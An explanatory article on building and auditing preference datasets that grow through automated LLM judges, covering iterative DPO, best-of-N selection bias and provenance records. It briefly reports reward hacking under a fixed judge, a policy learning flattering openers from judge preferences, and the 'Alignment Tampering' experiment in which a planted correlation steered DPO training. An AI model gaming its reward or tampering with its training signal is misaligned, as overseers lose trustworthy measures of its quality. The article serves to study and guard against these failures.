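# Training datasets that grow from automated evaluation: how to build them, what biases them and how to audit them

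## What a self-updating labelled dataset is

Developers of language models usually finish training with examples of better and worse answers. At first, paid annotators labelled these examples by reading two answers to the same question and marking the one they preferred. Increasingly, another language model does the labelling. If a developer runs that second model over the outputs of each new version of the model being trained, stores the labels and trains the next version on them, the labelled dataset grows by itself. Because it can grow without anyone reading the rows, errors in them may go unnoticed.

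The *policy* is the model that writes the answers and gets trained. The *judge* is the automated evaluator that scores or compares the answers. It is usually a language model with a rubric, which is a written description of what earns a good mark. A *round* is one pass of writing, judging, storing and retraining.

### One prompt through one round

The example below uses an invented prompt, "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty," with invented answers and scores. Its steps follow the method that *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) applied to Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta.

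The policy writes four responses, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge reads each response on its own and gives it up to five points against a rubric that covers relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores wobble from one run to the next, so the judge marks every response three times and the pipeline takes the average. Suppose the averages come out at 4.3, 3.7, 3.0 and 2.3. The pipeline keeps the best response and the worst, drops the two in the middle, and would have thrown the pair away had the best and the worst tied. The stored row then looks like this:

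| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. |
| Chosen | Great question! Rain slowly washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks. Rivers carry the salt to the sea. The sun dries up some of the water but leaves the salt behind, so over millions of years it builds up. |
| Rejected | The sea is salty because of its sodium chloride content. |
| Judge's scores | 4.3 and 2.3 |
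| Origin | Round 1, policy version 1, judge version 1 |

Training reads only the first three fields. The other two matter to whoever has to audit the dataset later.

The pipeline now retrains the policy on this row and a few thousand like it. The new policy starts round two by writing four responses to each prompt in a new batch. Yuan and colleagues stored 3,964 pairs in their first round and 6,942 in their second, for a total of 10,906.

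Researchers call this scheme iterative DPO, after the training method explained below. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, describes how the current model generates a preference dataset in round *t*, and how training on that dataset produces the model for round *t* + 1. Yuan and colleagues likewise trained each new model on the newest batch. A developer could instead retrain on everything stored so far, but then a bad batch from the first round would stay in the training data permanently.

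The recipe improved the model, at least when GPT-4 compared the outputs. The model trained on the first batch beat its predecessor on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%. The next model beat that one on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. GPT-4 is also an automated judge, so some of the gain could reflect preferences that the two judges share. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, so Yuan and colleagues thought the training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

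### Verdicts and what gets stored

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a judge as a function $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where the $C_i$ are the candidate responses and $R$ is the result. With one candidate the judgment is point-wise, with two it is pairwise, and with more it is list-wise. The result can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

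For training, most of this is reduced to two kinds of stored item. A *pass/fail label* records whether a single response is acceptable, without comparing it to another. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Pass/fail labels can yield pairs when one response to a prompt passes and another fails, as with a right and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. If every response to a prompt passes, the labels yield no pairs.

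In a preference pair, the "chosen" response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A pass label, by contrast, applies to one response on its own. People who read "chosen" as "good" when going through a stored dataset will misread many rows.

A judge can also compare the two responses directly instead of scoring them. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, did this on a small scale to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write less formulaic Chinese. The model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, which Qian formed into 382 pairs. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Qian kept the 307 pairs on which both verdicts agreed as preference pairs, using 240 for training and holding back 67 for testing.

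### From a stored pair to a changed model

To learn from a pair, a training method needs some account of how verdicts relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the difference:

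$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. This is the mathematical form of Lambert's remark about "chosen", because it means that pairs carry information only about differences in reward, not about its absolute level.

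One way to use the formula is to train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score. Training makes the stored verdicts as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over the pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting policy.

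Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate network. They began from a known result. If a policy $\pi$ is the best possible one for some reward under that drift penalty, then the reward must equal

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy (normally a frozen copy from before training), $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward $c(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy itself, with $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and each difference of logarithms written as the logarithm of a ratio:

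$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO.

The example below applies it to the row about the sea, with invented log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yuan et al. and Qian both used.

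| Response | Log-probability, frozen copy | Log-probability after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −80 | −78 | +2 |
| Rejected | −20 | −23 | −3 |

Before training, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After training, the term in brackets is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The policy still assigns the rejected answer a far higher probability than the chosen one, mostly because short texts are more probable than long ones, but the loss depends only on the shift relative to the frozen copy.

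If the judge had labelled this pair backwards, the loss for the same trained policy would be 0.974 instead of 0.474. Rafailov and colleagues show that the training step gives a pair more weight the more the policy's own ordering disagrees with the label. The weight here is 0.38 with the correct label and 0.62 with the label flipped. A wrong label therefore gets the most weight on pairs that the policy has already learned to order correctly, which is one reason label errors are more worrying than their share of the rows suggests.

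### A pair records which response won, and nothing about why

The chosen answer in the stored row explains where the salt comes from, but it is also about four times as long as the other answer, uses simpler words and opens with "Great question!" Any of these could have led the judge to prefer it. The DPO loss contains no term for the reason, so training raises the probability of the whole text, including the flattery. If the winning responses in thousands of rows have warm openings, the policy learns to write them.

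Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created an extreme case of this in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a model so that, on prompts containing the phrase "can you", its good answers tended to mention the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom responses became the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. The better response was chosen nearly every time, but in 41.21% of pairs only the chosen response contained "AI", against 0.12% where only the rejected one did. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself. Given two responses with nearly the same content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Training on these pairs with DPO still raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to nearly 100%. The correlation was planted and unusually strong, and when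 they broke the link between the word and quality, selecting high-reward responses no longer favoured the word.

Storing the judge's written explanation next to the verdict helps an auditor, but it helps training only if the training method uses the explanation. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem in training judges, where a written rationale in the data goes unused when the reward depends only on whether the final verdict matches the reference label.

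### What can move between rounds

Rafailov and colleagues assumed a static dataset of human comparisons. One dataset they trained on contained 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. Someone can check a sample from such a dataset once and rely on the result as long as the file stays the same. A growing dataset needs repeated checks, because everything that goes into it can change from one round to the next.

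The responses change by design, since each round's policy generates new ones. The prompts may change too. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues used a fixed model to generate new prompts. In a further test, they used the newly trained model instead, so the policy influenced the prompts as well as the responses.

The judge can also change between rounds. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the policy and the judge are the same network, so every retraining also replaces the judge. Yuan and colleagues regard this as the main attraction and report that the model's judging improved along with its writing, though they expect the effect to level off. It also means that a score of 4 from round one and a score of 4 from round two come from different judges. An earlier version of iterative DPO avoided this problem by keeping a fixed external reward model. But according to *Reinforcement Learning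 for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, a fixed judge stops giving useful feedback as the policy improves and invites reward hacking, where the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. Neither choice is obviously right, but a developer who changes the judge at least needs to record which version labelled each row.

### Why people build them, and where the practice began

Human labels are slow and expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as six weeks of weekly batches, with much of the early data likely to be discarded, and puts the price of a small contract at around $500,000. An automated judge can label a batch whenever the developer has one. The delay also matters because Lambert reports that preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, although he concedes that the evidence for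 this is not well documented. By the time human labels arrive, the model that wrote the responses may be out of date.

The large-scale use of AI verdicts as training labels goes back to *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They showed a language model two responses and one of 16 written principles, and asked it, as a multiple-choice question, which response was less harmful. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a reward model. They used AI labels partly for speed, since they could then change the objective without collecting new human labels. When the labelling model didn't reason step by step, storing its probability for each option gave much better results than storing only the winner. The row about the sea would lose that information, because the label "chosen" doesn't record how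 narrowly the response won.

A year later, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) released *UltraFeedback*, an open dataset built the same way. For each of 63,967 instructions, they collected four responses from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response, which gave 340,025 comparison pairs. Each dataset was labelled in a single effort. Iterative DPO added the loop, in which the model trained on one batch writes the responses for the next.

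### Three separate questions

Anyone deciding whether to train on such a dataset needs to know whether its labels are right. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as biased wherever its probability of preferring one response to another differs from a person's. People can estimate this difference by labelling some of the rows the judge labelled.

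A dataset with perfect labels can still be unrepresentative. A dataset full of questions from ten-year-olds, for example, is a poor guide to how a model should answer a lawyer. The recipe above also keeps only the best and worst of four responses and discards ties, so close calls are scarce in the dataset even if they are common in use. Relabelling the stored rows cannot reveal this, because it only checks the items that were kept.

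Training on the rows may also change what the pipeline stores next, which can't happen with a fixed dataset. In Qian's experiment, the shorter response won in 68% of the pairs on which both verdicts agreed. After training on 240 such pairs, the policy's median response fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. Qian caught this with a length check and rejected the model. If that policy had written the next batch, the judge would have been choosing between very short essays, and all its new labels could still have been correct.

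## Building the pipeline that turns verdicts into training data

To run the loop, a developer has to choose prompts, get responses, judge them, turn the verdicts into training examples, remove duplicates, store the examples and release a fixed version of the dataset for training. The programming isn't hard, but every step has several reasonable options, and an early shortcut can make a later check impossible.

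Four teams have published enough detail to compare. In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a chat model, WizardLM-β, compete against stronger models before an automated judge, then trained it on the results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked and relabelled 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets to train reward models. In an undated engineering post, the e-commerce company Shopify describes how four language models cleaned the training data for Sidekick, its assistant for merchants. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta developed 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's preference labels came from trained annotators and its goal was user engagement, so its account is more useful for understanding how to run a loop like this than for understanding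 AI verdicts.

### Choosing the prompts

Logged user requests are the obvious source because they show what people really ask, but they can lack examples the model needs. Sidekick turns plain-English requests into Shopify's query language. Its training data consisted of tens of thousands of production queries that had all passed evaluation, so it included no refusals. When a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, which Shopify doesn't record, the model wrote a query that found nobody, and the merchant could conclude that no customers were doctors. Judging the same logs more carefully would not have helped, because they contained no correct refusals. Shopify had to get about 600 ordinary queries and 602 refusals from Toloka, a data-labelling company.

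Logs also over-represent whatever is popular. Meta limited any one character to 3% of the conversations and kept opening turns to at least 10% of the samples. It also used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, to remove near-duplicate prompts.

Another option is to concentrate on prompts where the model does badly. Luo and colleagues tested this using Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. Training on 10,000 examples where WizardLM-β had lost to another model gave a rating of 1108. A random 10,000 gave 1072, and all 30,000 examples gave 1079. Liu and colleagues automated a similar idea. They ran their current reward model on human-labelled pairs, noted the probability $p$ it gave to the human verdict, and fetched $k$ similar pairs for labelling, where

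$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Eight similar pairs are added for each pair the reward model gets wrong, and one for each pair it gets right with 90% confidence. The drawback of either method is that the dataset becomes harder than ordinary use.

Prompts also become outdated. Meta's prompts are partial conversations, so they contain replies from whichever model was live at the time. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the newer prompts raised engagement per active user by 10.6% and the share of users who engaged by 1.6%, compared with the older prompts.

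### Getting the responses

Existing responses are the cheapest to use. Liu and colleagues first tried to sample new responses to their prompts but couldn't afford it at that scale. Reusing old pairs makes sense for a general reward model, but it is less attractive for training a policy because, as Lambert points out, preference data works best when the responses come from that policy or a closely related model.

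Sampling from the current policy captures the mistakes it really makes, but the best candidate response can be no better than what the policy can already write. Luo and colleagues avoided this limit by adding responses from other models, and stronger opponents helped. The 7-billion-parameter WizardLM-β scored 1214 after one round against Command R+, Qwen1.5-72B and OpenChat 3.5, and 1266 with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and WizardLM-2 as opponents.

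This makes the result look less like self-improvement and more like copying from better models. WizardLM-β wrote only about 1,100 of the 19,300 chosen responses in the first DPO round, and 2,300 of 16,800 in the third.

### Judging them

Scoring eight responses one at a time takes eight judge calls. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With comparisons, the judge doesn't have to keep a consistent scale across separate calls, but the number of calls grows roughly with the square of the number of responses.

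Luo and colleagues combined scoring with pairwise comparison. Their judge, Llama 3 70B, scored two responses together, giving each a score from 1 to 10 with an explanation, then repeated this with the order swapped. They estimated that 16 GPUs could write and judge the responses for a million such comparisons in nine days. They chose an open model over GPT-4 to save money, and found that the two judges ranked a set of chat models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 99%. This gives only limited support for the training labels, because a ranking averages over thousands of verdicts. Two judges can agree on the ranking while disagreeing about many of the individual verdicts used for training.

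Liu and colleagues randomised the order of the responses instead of judging each pair in both orders. A judge that favours the first position then won't consistently favour one source of responses, though it can still get individual rows wrong. They also asked several models, each more than once, and combined the answers.

Shopify's panel was stricter. Each of the four judges saw human-labeled example queries and then sorted production queries independently. Problem queries went into mutually exclusive categories, such as "missing capability" or "wrong skill". Shopify accepted a label change only if all four judges agreed on both the decision and the reasoning, because it would rather miss a valid refusal than teach the model to refuse a legitimate request.

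All of Shopify's results are self-reported. The judges' accuracy was near 90% on the human-labelled set, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Shopify also took the examples in the judges' prompts from that set, and doesn't say whether it left them out of the comparison. The finished skill's score rose from 0.619 to 0.798, although part of this came from adding refusals to a dataset that had none. Merging the human and production data without any judging is a fairer baseline, and it scored 0.762. Shopify gives no sample size or margin of error for the 0.036 difference.

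Requiring unanimous labels may not improve a dataset enough to justify discarding the other rows. At Meta, three annotators labelled each of a set of pairs. A reward model trained only on the unanimous pairs agreed with unanimous test labels 70.86% of the time, compared with 70.96% for a model trained on every pair, with one of the three labels picked at random. Nie and colleagues caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Whether Shopify stores a customer's occupation is a factual question, so requiring unanimity may still have been right for Shopify.

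### What human labels add to automatic labelling

The best evidence on this comes from Liu and colleagues, because they ran their pipeline with and without people. In the first stage, human annotators labelled a reference set and language models labelled a larger set for training. The team trained a reward model on the larger set, tested it on the reference set, fetched new pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, and had the language models label them too. Each labelling prompt included up to eight similar pairs with human labels. The team ran this loop eight times and collected about a million pairs.

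The second stage needed no annotators. The pipeline kept a public pair if its label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage, and otherwise used the language models' verdict. It also filtered the pairs with another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million remained.

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison on an early version of the dataset, using only the first stage, and averaged each reward model's scores over several benchmarks. After eight iterations, training on the original labels gave 72.2. Filtering with language models and a reward model, but no human guidance, gave 74.2. The human-guided version gave 79.0, and 83.0 when they also reversed the labels the process had judged wrong. They couldn't afford to run the automatic labelling at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, so better judges may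 since have narrowed the gap between the automatic and human-guided versions.

The benefit of human labels depended on what the annotators had to work with. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain. It reached 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and frontier language models, under strict rules, and made the final decision themselves. A developer who pays for quick, unaided human labels shouldn't expect the 3.2-point gain.

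The effort was moderate for a dataset of this size, with fewer than 20 annotators working over about nine months at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Liu and colleagues put the human-verified portion at fewer than 500,000 pairs, although at their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week the total would be closer to 100,000. They also sketch a $50,000 version, with 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 guided model labels at $0.05 each. Those labels would use the whole budget, leaving nothing for the large automatic stage that the sketch also includes.

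### Turning verdicts into training examples

The simplest way to turn verdicts into training data is to keep responses that pass and train the policy to reproduce them, which is supervised fine-tuning. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes a pipeline that attaches checkable constraints to each translation task and keeps only the outputs that satisfy all of them, which yielded 1.97 million training records. Meta's version samples several responses and stores the one with the highest reward only if that reward clears a fixed threshold. Supervised examples work even when every response passes, but they don't show the policy what to avoid.

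Preference pairs include the bad response, and they can be used to train the policy directly with DPO or to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The rule for picking pairs affects what the policy learns, so it should be applied in a separate step that can be rerun with different settings.

Luo and colleagues used all three methods in sequence. They trained a first model on 10,000 conversations (D0) and divided 276,000 further instructions into nine parts of about 30,000 (D1 to D9). In round one, the model competed on D1, and wherever it lost, the winner's response became a supervised target. The retrained model competed on D2, which supplied winning and losing responses for DPO. The model that came out of DPO competed on D3, which supplied pairs for a reward model and reinforcement learning. Later rounds did the same with new parts and kept the old data. The results for the 7-billion-parameter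 model were:

| Round | Supervised data | DPO data | Reinforcement learning data | Elo | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D0 | none | none | 871 | 57.75 |
| 1 | D0, D1 | D2 | D3 | 1214 | 65.21 |
| 2 | D0, D1, D4 | D2, D5 | D3, D6 | 1246 | 66.82 |
| 3 | D0, D1, D4, D7 | D2, D5, D8 | D3, D6, D9 | 1274 | 68.08 |

The Elo scores may be biased, because Llama 3 both labelled the training data and judged the test contests. But the last column, which averages four tests with fixed answers and no judge, follows the same pattern, so the improvement isn't only a better fit to Llama 3's verdicts. In both columns most of the gain came in the first round. Of the 343 Elo points gained in that round, 246 came from the supervised step, when the model learned to imitate the winners.

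The number of supervised examples also fell as the model improved, because it lost less often. In round one, Luo and colleagues required the winner to lead by three points on the judge's scale, which left 14,600 examples. They lowered the threshold to one point in the later rounds but got only 11,300 and then 7,800.

### Removing duplicates and contradictions

A row that appears twice counts twice in the training loss. Exact matching finds only identical copies, so Luo and colleagues added MinHash, a technique that detects texts sharing many fragments. Comparing embeddings can also catch paraphrases, but it may remove prompts that look alike and need different answers. Each new batch has to be compared with everything stored so far, since the same popular request will turn up in every round.

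Contradictions are easier to miss. Liu and colleagues treated rows as duplicates if they had the same conversation, chosen response and rejected response. Under that rule, a pair and its copy with the labels reversed count as different rows, so both stay. If $z$ is the term in brackets in the DPO loss, the two rows together contribute $-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z)$, which is lowest at $z = 0$, where the policy starts. Together, they hold the policy where it was. It is safer to match on the prompt and the two responses regardless of their order, and to investigate any pair that has received both verdicts.

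Shopify ran into the same problem with single labels. When it merged its human-labelled data with its production data, some queries appeared as successes in one source and as refusals in the other, and fine-tuning on the mixture brought little improvement. Shopify originally created the panel to clean up those conflicts.

### The provenance record

Each stored row needs a provenance record, which describes how the row was produced. The table below shows an example for the row about the salty sea, with invented details, and lists the check that would fail if each field were missing.

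| Field | Value for this row | Check that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt source | Generated prompts, batch 1 | Comparing results between kinds of prompt |
| Policy version | Version 1 wrote both responses | Telling whether the data still resembles the current policy's output |
| Sampling settings | Four responses, temperature 0.7 | Separating a change in the policy from a change in the randomness setting |
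| Judge version and rubric | Judge 1, with the full text of its prompt | Separating better responses from a more lenient judge |
| Both presentation orders | Empty, since the judge read each response alone | Measuring how often the order decides the verdict |
| Raw scores | 5, 4, 4 for the chosen response; 2, 2, 3 for the rejected one | Applying a new threshold to old rows, or estimating the judge's noise |
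| Discarded candidates | The two middle responses, with their scores | Finding out what the pairing rule removed |
| Reason for inclusion | Best and worst of four, no tie | Estimating anything about ordinary use |

Meta's twelfth version shows why the prompt source matters. The reward models scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a gap between the two rates as a sign of overfitting, which they can measure only if the dataset labels each prompt with its source.

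The pipeline should store the policy version separately for each response, because different models may have written the two responses in a pair, as in most Arena Learning pairs. It should also store the sampling settings. If the responses in a later round start to look alike, the policy could have lost variety, or someone could just have lowered the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

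A record needs more than the model's name to identify the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of calibrating a judge by rewriting its prompt whenever its scores differed from those of experts. The resulting versions would be indistinguishable in records that contain only the model's name. Under the documentation guidelines in *LLJ Cards* (2026), users should report the model, the final prompt, the scoring function and any later processing of the scores. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system whose operators test every revision of the judge on human-labelled examples that they keep renewing. If a revision is faulty, the version field lets them find the rows it labelled.

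The pipeline should store the verdicts for both presentation orders, even when they conflict and the pair is left out of training. In Qian's experiment, they conflicted on about a fifth of the pairs. If Qian had stored only the pairs that survived, the judge would have appeared perfectly consistent. The pipeline should also store raw scores, because a developer who changes the minimum lead between rounds, as Luo and colleagues do, needs them to apply the new rule to old rows. Nie and colleagues found that reward scores often reflect things like length when compared across different prompts, so a 4 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 4 on another.

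Rejected data is worth keeping because it can turn out to be valuable. When Liu and colleagues took pairs from the 14 million they had rejected, reversed the labels and added them to the training data, the average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They call this result purely empirical because they had no budget to check the reversed pool thoroughly.

Recording why each example was included helps keep readers from mistaking the dataset's failure rate for the system's. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a test set of roughly 900 human-labelled explanations, about 54% of them failures because the team deliberately added difficult cases. In live use, more than 75% of explanations passed, with up to three retries allowed. A reader who didn't know how the team chose the test set could conclude that most of the system's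 output was bad.

### Keeping raw verdicts and freezing releases

Eventually a better judge will become available, and some of its verdicts will differ from the old labels. It is safer to add each new verdict as a separate entry, with its judge version and date, than to overwrite the old labels. A written rule then determines the label to use in training, for example "use the newest judge's verdict, but leave out the pair if two judges disagree".

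Overwriting labels erases the record of which ones were reversed, which a developer needs to check the reversals and undo any that are wrong. Liu and colleagues ran such a check by having people review a sample of the pairs whose labels the pipeline had kept or reversed. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. Overwriting also means that a bad judge update can spoil every earlier round at once, with no clean copy to restore.

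The store keeps changing, so training should read from a release, which is a numbered file that nobody edits after the developer makes it. The developer saves each release with the rule that produced it and a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do). *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges fail to notice, kept a comparable record of its experiments, with every judge prompt, a snapshot for each round and a ledger of its predictions tied to specific code versions.

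Without a release, a developer who finds a fault in a model can't tell which rows it was trained on, or fairly compare two training runs if the data changed between them. Meta names each reward model after the last batch of data in its training set, which made it possible to test every model on every batch. The model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of that batch's pairs from pre-written conversations, but on only 57.2% of the pairs in the October batch. Adding the October data to the training set raised the figure for that batch to 72.1%. The drop on new data would have been much harder to see if all the data had been in a single growing file.

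Separate releases also make it easier to decide how much old data to keep. Luo and colleagues added to their earlier data in every round, whereas Meta rebuilds its set of high-reward responses from recent traffic for each new model. A developer who keeps the original store unchanged can try both approaches, and can leave a bad batch out of the next release without deleting it. Whichever data a release includes, it should be split into training and test sets by prompt rather than by pair. Qian used 24 prompts for training and eight for testing, so that no test pair shared a prompt with a training pair.

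## Choosing which comparisons enter the dataset

Four responses to the prompt about the sea make six possible pairs, and the pipeline stores only one. The policy learns only from that pair, which differs from the other five. Across a whole dataset, this causes selection bias even if the judge never makes a mistake.

A pipeline selects data at four points: when it logs prompts, when it gets candidate responses, when it picks a pair from them, and when it filters the pairs.

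### Prompts that yield no pairs

Suppose a pipeline forms a pair only when one response to a prompt passes and another fails. If the policy passes a fraction $p$ of the time on some prompt, the chance that $N$ responses include both a pass and a fail is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With four responses per prompt, a prompt that the policy gets right half the time yields a pair in 88% of cases, while one that it gets right 95% or 5% of the time yields a pair in only 19%. Even if users ask all three kinds equally often, the medium prompts contribute almost five times as many pairs as either of the other two. The hardest prompts, where the policy most needs improvement, are therefore underrepresented in the dataset.

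Other prompt filters are deliberate. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) describes removing every prompt that requires an objectively correct answer, which left 27,734 entries. This filter makes sense for studying judge preferences, since correctness would otherwise decide most comparisons. Training a general assistant on the same data would be a bad idea, because the pairs would rarely penalise a wrong answer.

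A developer who reuses logs of past comparisons may get many lopsided contests and few close ones. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, one model won about 82% of those votes in the median pair. Lee attributes this to selection, since comparisons with a clear winner attract more votes.

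### Candidates that all share a fault

Suppose all four responses claim that the salt in the sea comes from fish. The judge can correctly pick the clearest one, but the row still won't teach the policy that rivers carry salt to the sea from rocks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the general point that if the pairs include no responses of high true quality, the data may not determine how much reward such responses deserve, and DPO gets no direct signal to make them more likely.

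Adding responses from a stronger model helps, but the label may then partly reflect which model wrote the response. In Arena Learning, for example, other models wrote nearly all the chosen responses in the first DPO round. *AIR* (2025), an analysis of how to build preference datasets, recommends pairing one response from the policy with one from another model. This guarantees that the candidates differ, but if the other model wins nearly every time, an auditor can't tell whether the labels reflect quality or just which model wrote the response.

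### What best-of-N selection does to correct labels

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes pipelines that sample $N$ responses from a base distribution (the range of responses the policy might write) and label the best one as chosen. The rejected response is either a random one of the other $N-1$ (best-versus-random) or the worst one (best-versus-worst). The two methods are identical at $N=2$. The paper assumes that the judge never errs, so any distortion comes from the selection alone.

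The chance that a particular response $y$ becomes the chosen one is

$$P_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x) = F(x,y)^N - F^-(x,y)^N$$

where $F$ is the chance that a random response to the prompt is no better than $y$, and $F^-$ is the chance that it is strictly worse. The first term is the probability that all $N$ candidates are no better than $y$. Subtracting the probability that they are all strictly worse leaves the cases in which $y$ is the best one drawn.

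If a policy has ten equally likely responses of different quality, the best one has $F = 1$ and $F^- = 0.9$. The pipeline chooses it $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of the time at $N=2$ and $1 - 0.9^8 = 57\%$ at $N=8$. The fifth-worst response has $F = 0.5$ and $F^- = 0.4$, and the pipeline chooses it 9% of the time at $N=2$ and 0.3% at $N=8$.

The same arithmetic works when quality varies continuously. The table below also gives the share of pairs in which both responses come from the middle half of the policy's output.

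| N | Chosen response is in the top tenth | Both in the middle half, best-versus-random | Both in the middle half, best-versus-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 34% | 18% | 6% |
| 8 | 57% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

At $N=8$, a best-versus-worst dataset contains almost no pairs of middling responses, although these make up a quarter of randomly drawn pairs.

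### What a reward model learns from these pairs

To get an exact answer, Pukdee and colleagues first consider a variant in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the policy, independent of the $N$ candidates. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model then learns

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \log P_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ in a single attempt and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. A better response always gets a higher reward, so the ranking is right.

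The size of the gaps depends on $N$, however. In the example with ten responses, the gap in reward between the best and the fifth from the bottom is 0.75 at $N=2$ and 5.2 at $N=8$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first gap means that the better response wins 68% of the time and the second that it wins 99.4% of the time. The two responses are exactly the same in both cases. A developer who changes $N$ between rounds therefore can't compare reward gaps across them. In general, the gap between a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$ is

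$$N \log \frac{F(x,y)}{F(x,y')} + \text{a term that stays bounded as } N \text{ grows}$$

These formulas don't hold exactly for the two methods that developers use in practice. In the independent variants, the rejected response is sometimes better than the chosen one, which keeps the learned gap finite. In best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairs, the chosen response is always better, so an unrestricted reward model could keep lowering its loss by widening every gap. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the reward model's outputs have a fixed limit, the learned gaps approach those of the independent variants as $N$ grows. The mean squared difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ for best-versus-random and exponentially for best-versus-worst.

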